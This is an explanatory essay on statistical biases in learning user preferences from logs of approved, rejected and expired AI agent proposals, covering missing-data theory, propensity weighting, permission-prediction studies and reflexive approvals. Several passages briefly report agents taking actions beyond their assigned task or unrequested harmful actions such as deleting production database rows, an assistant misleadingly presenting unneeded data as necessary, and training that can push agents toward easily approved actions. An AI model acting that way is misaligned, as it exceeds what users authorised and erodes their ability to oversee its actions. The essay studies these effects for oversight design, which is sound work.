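# Biases in learning user preferences from logs of approved and rejected agent actions

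## What an approval log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending messages, editing files, booking appointments or buying things. Many agents stop before a consequential step, describe it and ask the user for permission. This request is called a proposal, and an approval log records proposals and their outcomes. The user either approves the proposal, rejects it (sometimes with a reason), or does not answer before the deadline, which is called an expiry.

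An approval log can hold hundreds or thousands of one person's small decisions about concrete actions. A learning system could use these to infer what that person wants, and then ask less often or propose better actions. But the log is a selective sample, because the agent chose what to ask about and the user chose what to answer, and both choices are related to what the user wants. Statisticians have worked on data with such gaps since the 1970s, and researchers on recommender systems (software that picks films, songs or products for a user) found the same problem in ratings. Their methods apply only partly to agents.

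### The approval loop

For example, an assistant might have access to one person's email and calendar. On a Tuesday morning it proposes moving a dentist's appointment that clashes with a meeting, sending a supplier a reply it has drafted, and accepting a webinar invitation. Each proposal lapses after 24 hours. The user approves the appointment change, rejects the reply with the comment "too formal", and does nothing about the webinar. By Wednesday the log has three new lines, one for each kind of outcome: approved, rejected and lapsed.

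Commercial products already work much like this. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the actions that need approval in the company's agent, Work, include sending an email through Gmail or Outlook, creating a calendar event and accepting an invitation. The user can choose "Continue", "Always allow" or "Decline". OpenAI's *Operator system card* describes a similar policy for an earlier agent, which required explicit confirmation for actions such as sending emails and deleting calendar events.

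These agents now do more while the user is elsewhere. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026. They work in the background and ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers and, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, let those in the US complete purchases in ChatGPT with their approval. Meta's rival agent can send emails and make payments through other apps, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). An agent that works around the clock will make some proposals while the user is away, and many requests will expire unanswered. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* also tells users that a dot "learns how you like to work", and approvals and rejections would be a plentiful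 source of data for any such learning.

Coding agents ask for permission even more often. In one week of command-line sessions, Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls (single steps such as running a command or editing a file), according to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026). Users approved 97.1% of those requests, almost exactly the 97% reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

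Suppose the email and calendar assistant has a log of 1,000 proposals. The user approved 600, rejected 100 and let 300 expire, and gave a reason for 30 of the rejections. The user therefore approved 60% of all proposals and about 86% of the 700 they answered. These figures differ only because the second excludes the 300 expired proposals. An analyst who assumes nothing about those 300 can conclude only that the user would have approved between 60% and 90% of all proposals.

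### When nobody answers

When an approval request expires, software usually drops the action. OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on the user's own computer, lets a pending request expire after 30 minutes by default and reports the timeout as a "terminal denial", according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*. The example agent in *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a guide from the workflow software maker Temporal, cancels the action in the same way whether the user rejected it or the request timed out. Other toolkits leave more to the developer. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* sets a seven-day limit, after which the developer is to "escalate or auto-reject". In Agno's *Timeout*, the developer writes a policy that the workflow applies on expiry. Mistral's page on approvals gives no rule for a request that stays open.

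Treating silence as a refusal is a sensible safety rule, but logging it as one is a mistake because silence and refusal are different events. Doing so in the running log would raise the number of rejections from 100 to 400, and a learner would conclude that the user dislikes many actions the user may never have seen.

A log can distinguish a user's refusal from a missing answer with very little extra work. In *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*, the developer El Bruno (2026) built a sample for Microsoft's Agent Framework that asks the user for approval up to five times and waits five seconds for each answer. A missing answer "is not a denial yet", so the program asks again. After the fifth timeout it denies the action, on the principle that "Silence is not consent." A typed "no" and the fifth timeout both return false, but the message for a typed "no" includes the user and the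 attempt number, while the message for the timeout describes the denial as automatic. The distinction is therefore lost unless the log stores the message. *How pending approvals work for agents*, by the small vendor AgentValet, handles this more directly by making "expired" a separate status from "denied".

An approval log can include approvals and rejections that no human made. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a fallback setting decides when OpenClaw needs an answer and no screen is available to show the question. The setting denies by default, but the machine's owner can change it to allow everything. Anyone who learns from such a log should first check who or what produced each outcome.

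The timeout rule probably affects behaviour too. If users know that silence cancels an action, they can refuse it by doing nothing and have no reason to press "reject". Ignoring the question is more of a nuisance when the program asks five times. So the same person could leave many rejections in one product's log and many expiries in another's.

### From possible action to recorded answer

Behind each line in the log is a chain of events, and information can drop out at every link.

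An approval log covers only the actions the agent proposes, which are a handful of those it could take. Exposure is the term for a possible action becoming a proposal, and the log has no record of actions without it. Some are missing because the model never thought of them or judged them unpromising, and others because the user already trusts them. When an OpenClaw user answers "allow-always", the program adds an entry to a list of permitted commands, and later commands that match it normally run without a question. Mistral's "Always allow" has the same effect for the length of a session. The actions a user trusts most can therefore stop appearing in the log soon after the user first chooses to always allow them.

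Automatic reviewers further reduce the number of user decisions in the log. Kiro's "Approve for me" feature has a language model check any action that the user's permission rules do not cover. Giri and Raina report that in a week of use inside Amazon, the rules handled around 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. Of the actions it reviewed, the model passed about 2% to the user, blocked under 1% and let nearly all the others run. The user's decisions in such a log therefore largely concern doubtful cases. If the approval rate fell after a user turned the feature on, an analyst could learn little about the user from the change, because the user would be judging a different set of actions. Similar selection may well occur with dots, which have a separate check before they act and Custom Rules that users write, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy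 into dots* (2026).

The next step is examination, which means that the user actually looks at a proposal the software has shown. Logs seldom record this. At best they record when a notification went out or a window opened. The webinar invitation may have expired because the phone was in a bag or because the user read it and wasn't interested, and the log entry would be the same in both cases.

The user then judges the proposal, but no log can record that judgement. Most purposes call for the user's considered endorsement, which is what they would decide after reading and understanding the proposal. An answer is only indirect evidence of this. Some approvals are reflexive, meaning that the user pressed the button without reading, so an answer does not prove that the user examined the proposal.

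A user who reads a proposal may not answer it, even if they have formed a view. They may be busy, undecided, or happy to let it expire. The number of expiries also depends on the deadline, which the developer chose. A user whose habits and preferences stay the same will let more proposals expire when the limit is 30 minutes than when it is seven days, so the 300 expiries in the running log reflect the developer's choice of deadline as well as the user's behavior.

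Most answers in an approval log come without a reason. In the running log, 70 of the 100 rejections have none, and neither do any of the 600 approvals, because the assistant does not ask for one. The agent's design also affects whether users can explain a rejection. After a "Decline", Mistral's agent either skips the step or asks the user how to proceed, and the user has an opening to explain only when it asks.

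The last item is the result of the action, which exists only if the user approved it. AgentValet's system fills in its result field only for actions that the user approved and the software then carried out. The assistant may learn how a supplier reacted to an approved reply, but it will never learn how the supplier would have reacted to one the user rejected.

A few symbols keep these links apart.

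| Symbol | Meaning | Is it in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| x | Recorded facts about a proposal: kind of action, wording, time, place in the queue | Yes, for all 1,000 |
| S | 1 if the agent proposed the action, 0 if it did not | Only the 1s |
| E | 1 if the user examined the proposal, 0 if not | Seldom |
| O | 1 if the user answered before the deadline, 0 if not | Yes: 700 ones and 300 zeros |
| A | The answer the user gave, or would have given if they had answered: 1 to approve, 0 to reject | Only where O = 1 |
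| Y | Considered endorsement: 1 if the user would endorse the action, 0 if not | Never |
| p | Probability of an answer given the recorded facts, P(O = 1 \| x) | No; the analyst estimates it |

A and Y can differ. A reflexive approval of a bad draft has A = 1 and Y = 0.

### Three kinds of missing answers

Whether the 300 unknown values of A do any harm depends on why they are missing. The standard classification of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in 1976 when an analyst may ignore the process that caused values to be missing.

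Answers are missing completely at random if the chance that an answer is missing does not depend on the proposal or the answer. Suppose a faulty server loses 30% of the assistant's notifications, regardless of content, and the user answers all the rest. Then P(O = 1 | x, A) is 0.7 for every proposal. The 700 answers are a random sample of the 1,000, so their approval rate of 86% holds for the whole log, apart from sampling error.

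Missing at random is a weaker condition. The chance that an answer is missing may vary with the recorded facts x, but among proposals with the same x it must not depend on whether the user would approve: P(O = 1 | x, A) = P(O = 1 | x). Suppose the user answers 80% of calendar proposals but only 40% of email drafts, because drafts take longer to read. Suppose also that drafts the user would approve lapse as often as drafts the user would reject. The log records which proposals are drafts, so an analyst can adjust for the difference.

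Answers are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been, even after the analyst accounts for everything in x. For example, a user might approve good drafts promptly but let bad ones lapse because rejecting them is tiresome. Two drafts with the same x then have different chances of an answer if the user likes only one of them, and the log doesn't record the user's opinion of a draft that lapsed.

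The category depends on what the log records as well as on the user. Suppose that in the second case the user would approve 700 of the 750 calendar proposals and 100 of the 250 drafts. If the log does not store the kind of action, the analyst has to treat all 1,000 proposals as one group, in which the user answered 75% of those they would approve and 50% of those they would reject. The user's behaviour is the same, but the missing answers are now MNAR because the log lacks a column for the kind of action.

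Recommender research has a close parallel. Saito (2020), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, names two main causes of selective ratings. One is the past recommendation policy, since a system that recommends popular items collects ratings mostly of popular items. The other is self-selection by users, who tend to watch and rate films they like, and who rate songs they love or hate more readily than songs they feel indifferent about. The agent's choice of proposals corresponds to the first cause and the user's silence to the second. Saito adds that most recommender studies nevertheless assume the data are missing completely at random. Anyone who quotes the 86% as this user's approval rate for all 1,000 proposals makes the same assumption.

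### Inverse propensity weighting

The most common correction is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a case ends up in the record, which for a proposal is the probability p that the user answers it. Each recorded case is then counted 1/p times. If the user answers two in five email drafts, p is 0.4 and each answered draft counts as 2.5 drafts.

The running log fits the second case above. The user answered 600 of the 750 calendar proposals (p = 0.8) and 100 of the 250 drafts (p = 0.4).

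| Answers in the log | Number | Weight | Stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, approved | 560 | 1.25 | 700 |
| Calendar, rejected | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Email draft, approved | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Email draft, rejected | 60 | 2.5 | 150 |

The weighted answers add up to 1,000 proposals, of which the user would approve 800, so the corrected approval rate is 80%. The simple average of 86% was too high because this user likes most calendar proposals and is also more likely to answer them, which makes them overrepresented in the log.

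For N proposals, the estimate is (1/N) × Σ (O × A / p), summed over all of them, with expired proposals contributing zero. This works because a proposal with propensity p = 0.4 has a 40% chance of counting 2.5 times and a 60% chance of not counting, so it counts once on average. Saito applies the same formula to a rating predictor, replacing A with the error on each rating, and shows that the weighted average is correct in expectation when the propensities are correct.

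That condition is hard to meet. Here the analyst can find p by counting, since there are only two kinds of proposal. With dozens of recorded facts, the analyst would need a statistical model to estimate p, and Saito considers it almost impossible to get the propensities of a real recommender exactly right. A wrong propensity makes the estimate wrong. If the analyst had set p for drafts at 0.5, the 100 answered drafts would have stood for 200 instead of 250, and the estimate would have been 78%.

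Small propensities make the weighted estimate unstable. If the user had answered only two drafts in every hundred, each answer would count 50 times, and one careless click could shift the estimate a long way. If the propensity is zero, there are no answers to weight. Even a long log contains no answers about paying bills if the assistant has never proposed paying one. Weighting therefore requires every relevant case to have some chance of entering the record, a condition statisticians call positivity.

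The method also needs the answers to be missing at random given x, which an analyst cannot confirm from the log. Suppose the user liked only 40 of the 250 drafts and approved them all, and disliked the other 210, rejecting 60 and letting 150 lapse. The log would still show 40 approvals, 60 rejections and 150 expiries, and the weighted estimate would still be 80%, but the user would have approved only 740 of the 1,000 proposals, or 74%. Weighting with the true propensities, which are 1 for a draft the user likes and 2/7 for one the user dislikes, would give the right result. To calculate the 2/7, however, an analyst would have to know from a source outside the log that the user disliked all 150 lapsed drafts, for instance by asking the user about some of them again.

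## Deciding what the log should be used to estimate

Weighting can recover the share of proposals the user would approve, which was 80% in the running example. But the builder of a learner usually wants to know whether the user really wanted the action, or whether it helped the user. A log may contain plenty of evidence about one of these three things but little about another, so the builder has to decide what to estimate before choosing a method.

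### Approval, endorsement and outcome

A learner can predict approval, P(A = 1 | x), considered endorsement, P(Y = 1 | x), or the outcome, P(W = 1 | x). W is 1 if the user ends up better off with the action than without it.

A, Y and W can differ for the same proposal. Suppose the email and calendar assistant proposes accepting a supplier's offer of 500 boxes at 8% off, with payment due in 14 days. The user is walking between meetings, recognises the supplier's name and approves, so A = 1. Had they read the terms, they would have seen that the bill falls due before their own customers pay, and they would have refused, so Y = 0. Then the supplier raises its prices by a fifth, a customer happens to pay early, and the user comes out ahead, so W = 1. With worse luck, W would have been 0, but A and Y would not have changed.

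The log never contains Y. W is even harder to obtain because it compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and nobody observes both. Someone also has to decide when to measure W and what counts as better off. Endorsement still matters when the outcome is good. For example, a person's refusal to let an agent read their medical letters counts even if no harm would come of it.

### What each use requires

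Predicting approval is enough if the aim is to interrupt users less often while they still make every decision. In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) imagine an agent that gathers the actions a user will probably allow into one batch for a single approval. If the user reads the batch, a wrong guess takes up only a little of their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should stop for further input. The builder of such a system has to be careful, because when the agent skips a question, it may go on to act without the user's approval.

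An agent should act without asking only if the user would endorse the action. Predicting that the user would have pressed the approval button is not enough, because asking also gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. For costly or irreversible actions, the builder should also look at outcomes and test the learner separately before it acts.

Ranking proposals also requires estimating endorsement, but only the order has to be right. If careless approvals raise the approval rate of every kind of proposal by ten points, the ranking doesn't change, but a rule that lets the agent act alone above 95% approval would admit actions the user endorses only 85% of the time. If careless approvals favour some kinds of proposal over others, the ranking goes wrong too. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes a ranker that learns which of several similar tools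 a user prefers, such as one coffee-ordering service over another. In the paper's simulation, the feedback is 1 exactly when the agent picks the tool the user wanted, so approval always matches endorsement, which may not be true in a real log.

Training a model on the log is the most demanding use because it changes what the agent proposes next and can teach the agent to prefer actions that are easily approved. Training requires an estimate of user endorsement, and measured outcomes where they exist.

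### Predicting permission decisions

Many commercial agents decide when to ask for permission without predicting anything about the individual user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they usually offered only one alternative to constant requests, AI guardrails, in which a model checks the agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a model of this kind to review 18 actions from a simulated day. The model allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Its decisions were the same for every participant because it had information about the task but none about the person.

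In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual users' decisions. They asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about passing data to a tool, such as a social security number to a tax service. They could choose to always share the data, to share it but be asked next time, to refuse but be asked next time, or to never share it. In five of the questions, the researchers included data that the task did not need.

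Participants' answers depended heavily on the kind of task, with "always share" chosen for 56% of entertainment requests and 22% of financial ones. Answers also varied with the sensitivity of the data and with participants' age, familiarity with AI and concern about privacy. Many people were consistent within a domain. About 85% allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home tasks, but only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel.

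Their predictor has two parts. A collaborative filter, a standard recommender method, predicts a person's answers from those of people who answered similarly. A language model then predicts "allow" or "deny" from the person's earlier decisions, some facts about the person and the filter's most confident predictions. The predictor was right on 85.1% of decisions kept out of its training data. When the researchers accepted just the high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user would have had to answer the rest. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. Adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised it by 10.8 percentage points.

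An agent in use would face harder cases than these. Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures cover only "always" and "never" answers. They leave out answers of the "ask me next time" kind, which made up more than half of participants' answers about data the task needed.

The study also shows that people's decisions can be far from good ones. 97% of participants shared unneeded data at least once. Participants who believed the assistant when it presented such data as necessary shared it about 78% of the time. A perfect predictor of these choices would reproduce the oversharing. The researchers defined "unneeded" from a list of what each tool requires, and some participants may have been content to share more, so these figures don't measure Y directly. They do suggest that many people would have answered differently if they had understood the request better.

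### Comparing accuracy with the commoner answer

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer. Wu and colleagues used 7,563 decisions, of which 5,244 were to allow, so always predicting "allow" would be right 69.3% of the time. The 85.1% accuracy is about 16 points better than that, and the 66.9% without history is about two points worse. In Kiro, users approve 97.1% of requests, so always predicting approval there would be more accurate than even the 94.4%.

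However, always predicting "allow" shares everything the user wanted to withhold. The model without history wrongly allowed 31% of the requests that participants had refused, and the full model allowed 15%. So the model without history is more useful than the constant guess, despite its lower accuracy.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much they harm the user. When the full model predicted "allow", it was right 92.8% of the time, so about one automatic share in 14 would go against the user's decision. If asking always produces the right answer, sharing without asking is better only when a wrong share is less harmful to the user than about 14 interruptions. That may be true for a music playlist, but surely not for a passport number.

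Earlier research on phone permissions faced the same problems. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) reports on 131 people who carried modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed an app's recent access to data such as their location or text messages. The answer had no effect on the app. Participants wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests. Android's rule at the time was to ask once per app and permission and then reuse the answer, which agreed with the median user 84% of the time. The researchers' model reached 96.8% agreement after 12 answers from a new user and 66.6% with none.

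The baseline should be higher than 60% because these figures are medians across users. Allowing everything matched the median user's answers 25% of the time, so denying everything would have matched 75%.

| Prediction | Reported accuracy | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, with the user's history | 85.1% | 69.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, without it | 66.9% | 69.3% |
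| Wijesekera and colleagues, after 12 answers | 96.8% | about 75% |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, with no answers | 66.6% | about 75% |

In both studies the model does worse than the constant guess until it has seen some of the user's own decisions. A description of the user is a poor substitute for those decisions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models facts about 1,000 real people, including their experience with AI and their stated attitudes to privacy, and asked the models to predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model matched 40.4% of answers, only about four percentage points more than with no description. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, so this figure is not comparable with the 85.1%. Stated attitudes alone often predicted answers less well than past experience with AI, because people who say they worry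 about privacy may share their data anyway.

Prediction accuracy varies widely between users, so an average can be misleading. Wijesekera and colleagues found that 53% of their participants allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, which makes them easy to predict from a few answers. For the other 47%, the model with no answers from the user was 56% accurate, about the same as denying everything. The agent study had a similar spread, with accuracy averaging 98% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 70% for the worst. A builder should therefore compare the learner with a baseline that always predicts the answer each user gives most often, and separately examine results for users who vary their decisions.

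High accuracy on answered requests may not carry over to the unanswered ones, even when approval is the only target. Cui and colleagues make this precise for PATH, their neural network for predicting permissions. Write ν(x) for the approval rate among answered requests, P(A = 1 | x, O = 1), and η(x) for the rate among all requests, P(A = 1 | x). They prove that, with high probability,

error ≤ √(C / 2π) + d(ν, η).

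The error is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the network's predictions and η. C covers the errors due to limited data, imperfect fitting and too simple a model, and π is the smallest propensity of any permission. The last term, d(ν, η), is the typical distance between the two approval rates. C can shrink towards zero with more data and a better model, but d(ν, η) does not shrink unless the answers are missing at random given x. In the running log, if the user disliked all 150 lapsed drafts, ν for drafts is 40% and η is 16%. Ten thousand more proposals of the same kind would not narrow that 24-point gap.

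### Choosing what an agent should do

Permission studies measure what people will tolerate, whereas *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) measured what people want an agent to do. The agent wrote long reports from scientific papers. Before each report, it proposed up to eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user ticked the ones they wanted and gave reasons. Over five weeks, 19 computer scientists made 8,103 such choices. These are probably closer to considered endorsement than a tap on a phone is, because the participants were paid for their time and had to explain their choices.

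Users selected 68% of the actions in the test data, so always predicting "selected" is 68% accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for "selected" and "not selected". Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that answer that were right with the share of actual cases that the model found. Always predicting "selected" gives a macro-F1 of only 0.40, because it never finds a rejected action, while random guessing gives about 0.50.

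The language model GPT-5 scored 0.683 when given only the target user's past choices, compared with 0.614 when given examples from all the users and 0.603 when given rules that users wrote to describe their ideal system. In a follow-up, users picked 86% of the actions that a model generated from their past choices and 82% of those it generated from the question alone.

Five months later, 18 of the participants answered four of their old questions again. Their new choices predicted the old ones with a macro-F1 of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same cases. Despite the similar overall scores, GPT-5 still has room to improve for some participants, because individual consistency ranged from 0.434 to 0.945 and GPT-5 did poorly on some of the most consistent people.

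Many of the reversals had good reasons. One participant first wanted a report on fall detection to open with definitions, because these suited its audience. The second time, they were reading the report themselves and didn't want the definitions, because they "already know what a fall is". Their preference depended on what the report was for, and a log that omits the purpose will make a sensible person look erratic. A builder who wants to know the best a learner could do should ask some users the same question twice and record why they wanted the action each time.

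Participants also judged whether the agent had carried out the chosen actions well, which separates a bad idea from bad execution. Neither judgement measures W, and Balepur and colleagues warn that users may find a response helpful even when it doesn't improve their eventual results.

### Learning from edits

When a user edits a draft before sending it, the log records more than approval or rejection. In the running log, the user rejected the reply to the supplier as "too formal". An edited version would have shown which phrases were too formal and what the user would rather say. It would also be good evidence that the user had read at least part of the draft.

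Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) defined a learning problem called PRELUDE in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In each round, the agent writes a draft y, which the user may edit into y′. The cost c is the edit distance between them, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turns y into y′. If the user changes nothing, the cost is zero. The agent tries to minimize the total cost over all rounds.

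Edit distance measures how much text the user changed, but not how much each change mattered. Suppose the draft reads "We hereby confirm delivery on Friday" and the user changes it to "We confirm delivery on Monday". Counting whole words, the edit distance is 2, from one deletion and one substitution. The deletion is a matter of taste, while the substitution prevents a delivery on the wrong day.

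Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to infer the preference behind each substantial edit and describe it in plain words, such as "informal, short, no closing". For a new draft, it looks up the preferences from the most similar past cases, merges them and adds the result to the model's instructions. Users can read and correct these preferences, which they could hardly do with changes to a model's weights. Over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, CIPHER needed less editing than the methods the researchers compared it with.

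When the user makes little or no change to a draft, CIPHER stores the preference it just used as the correct one for that case. This was reasonable in the experiments, because GPT-4 played the user and checked every draft against a hidden list of preferences. A real user may send a draft without reading it, and CIPHER would then treat the lack of edits as evidence that the preference it inferred was correct.

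*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also describes several ways to train a model's weights on one edit. The model can imitate the edited text, learn from a preference pair in which the edited version is the better one, or learn to reduce the edit distance. Imitation works well if users fix everything that is wrong, whereas a preference pair requires only that the edit be an improvement.

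The researchers tested imitation and preference pairs with simulated users. A thorough editor corrected a draft to match every preference they held, while a partial editor corrected it for only some of them. The table gives the average edit distance per word of the agent's draft after training. The test always used a thorough editor, so a lower distance is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
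|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating a partial editor's summaries achieved almost nothing, as the theory predicts. Combining the methods helped greatly with summaries but not with emails, so no method is a safe default. Misra and colleagues also tried training several models and choosing among them by the edit costs observed in use. This narrowly achieved the smallest worst-case shortfall across the four settings. Language models did all the editing, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for people.

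An approval log should store both versions of any draft the user changes, because recording the case as a plain approval would credit the agent with words the user removed. But edits exist only when the agent lets the user change a proposal and the user thinks the draft is worth repairing. The user is more likely to reject a very poor draft or let it expire, which leaves no corrected text to learn from.

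## How much an approval shows

For most approvals, the user makes no edit and the log records only a button press. A learner then needs a rule for how much that press should raise its estimated probability that the user endorses the action. The most detailed figures come from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

### Commands and plans

Users of Kiro and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve about 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% for Claude Code. These rates exclude actions the agents take without asking. In the week that Giri and Raina examined, 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with a setting that lets every tool run without approval, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that many Claude Code users have standing rules that automatically allow common commands.

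Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission requests as a sign that many users click through commands reflexively, and the higher rejection rate for plans seems to support this.

But plans and commands differ in ways that affect how often users reject them. A plan covers many steps, any of which might give the user a reason to object. It also gives the user more information to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative kind of presentation. And a user who rejects a plan may only want it changed, whereas a command is usually part of work the user has already asked for. Some of the 36-point gap would therefore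 probably remain even if users read both in full.

### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested users' attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

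Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This order effect needs a separate correction.

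With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The larger doubt is whether testers behave like users. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer connected to a live database has more reason to look before approving. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Anthropic also makes the classifier that did so well, and it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

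Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is equally consistent with one tester in seven reading every prompt and with each tester reading one prompt in seven.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. An action at 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

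These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, so auto mode would have a slightly higher rate. Users may also have chosen their mode based on how risky the work was, and some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run under a standing rule, without a prompt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how often people read what they approve.

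### A simple model of reading

An approval is weaker evidence of what the user wants if they often approve proposals without reading them. In the running log, the user approved 600 of 700 proposals and rejected 100. Suppose they read half of the 700, judged those correctly, and approved the rest unread. All 100 rejections would then come from the half they read, and the unread half would contain about 100 more proposals they didn't want. The user would endorse only about 500 of the 600 proposals they approved.

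In general, let a be the share of answered proposals that the user reads, and g the share they would endorse on reading. The user rejects a proposal only if they read it and don't endorse it, which happens with probability a(1 − g). So

P(approve) = 1 − a(1 − g).

In this model, the user always approves a proposal they endorse, whether or not they read it. They approve one they don't endorse only if they haven't read it, which happens with probability 1 − a. By Bayes' rule, an approval therefore multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1/(1 − a). In the example this factor is 2, so the odds rise from 5:2 to 5:1. A rejection shows with certainty that the user doesn't endorse the proposal, because they never reject one they endorse.

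If a is 0.136, as in the tester study, and users approve 97% of actions, as in real use, then 0.03 = 0.136 × (1 − g), so g is about 78%. An approval then raises the probability that the user endorses the action only from about 78% to about 80%. Many other pairs of a and g would give the same approval rate.

| Share read (a) | Share endorsed on reading (g) | Endorsed, given an approval | Odds multiplied by |
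|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 41% | 1.05 |
| 13.6% | 78% | 80% | 1.16 |
| 30% | 90% | 93% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 94% | 97% | 2 |
| 100% | 97% | 100% | no limit |

The 78% is an illustration, not a finding about Claude Code users, because it combines a figure from developers doing their own work (97%) with one from paid testers in a test environment (13.6%).

A tester could read the command and fail to see what was wrong with it, so the 13.6% reflects both reading and recognising danger. If readers recognised the danger half the time, the testers must have read about 27% of prompts. This wouldn't change g as long as readers miss ordinary unwanted actions equally often, because the rejection rate depends only on the share of unwanted actions that the user catches, which is the product of the two probabilities. Everyday mistakes may be harder to spot than a blatant threat, which would put g below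 78%. They may instead be easier to spot, because developers know their own projects, and g would then be higher.

The model gives a firmer result for plans. Because users reject only plans they have read, the 39% rejection rate means they read at least 39% of plans. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that the user endorses the plan by at least 1.6. For single commands, the same reasoning shows only that users read at least 3% of them.

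A single value of *a* is too crude, because people read some requests more carefully than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These self-reports probably overstate how carefully people read. Still, they suggest that approval of a deletion is better evidence than approval of a routine test run, so a builder should estimate *a* separately for each kind of action.

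Repeated approvals are harder to interpret. Suppose the user approves the same weekly reminder ten times. If they have a 0.136 chance of reading each one, independently of the others, the ten approvals multiply the odds that they want the reminder by 4.3, which raises the probability from 78% to 94%. But if the user either always reads reminders or never does, and the chance that they always do is 0.136, ten approvals are no stronger evidence than one. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences because they may come from fatigue.

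A learner can use the formula directly when it fits g to a log, scoring each approval by log(1 − a(1 − g)). Scoring approvals by log g would treat every one as an endorsement. With a at 0.136 and g at 0.78, one rejection pulls the estimate about 32 times as hard as one approval under the first score, and about 3.5 times as hard under log g.

### Routine actions or unread prompts

An approval rate of 97% may simply mean that the agent mostly asks about acceptable actions. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Kiro's automatic reviewer allowed actions at almost exactly the same rate as people had approved requests. Anthropic's engineers ran an early version of their classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and it blocked only 0.4% of the benign ones. They could collect only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, because such cases are rare.

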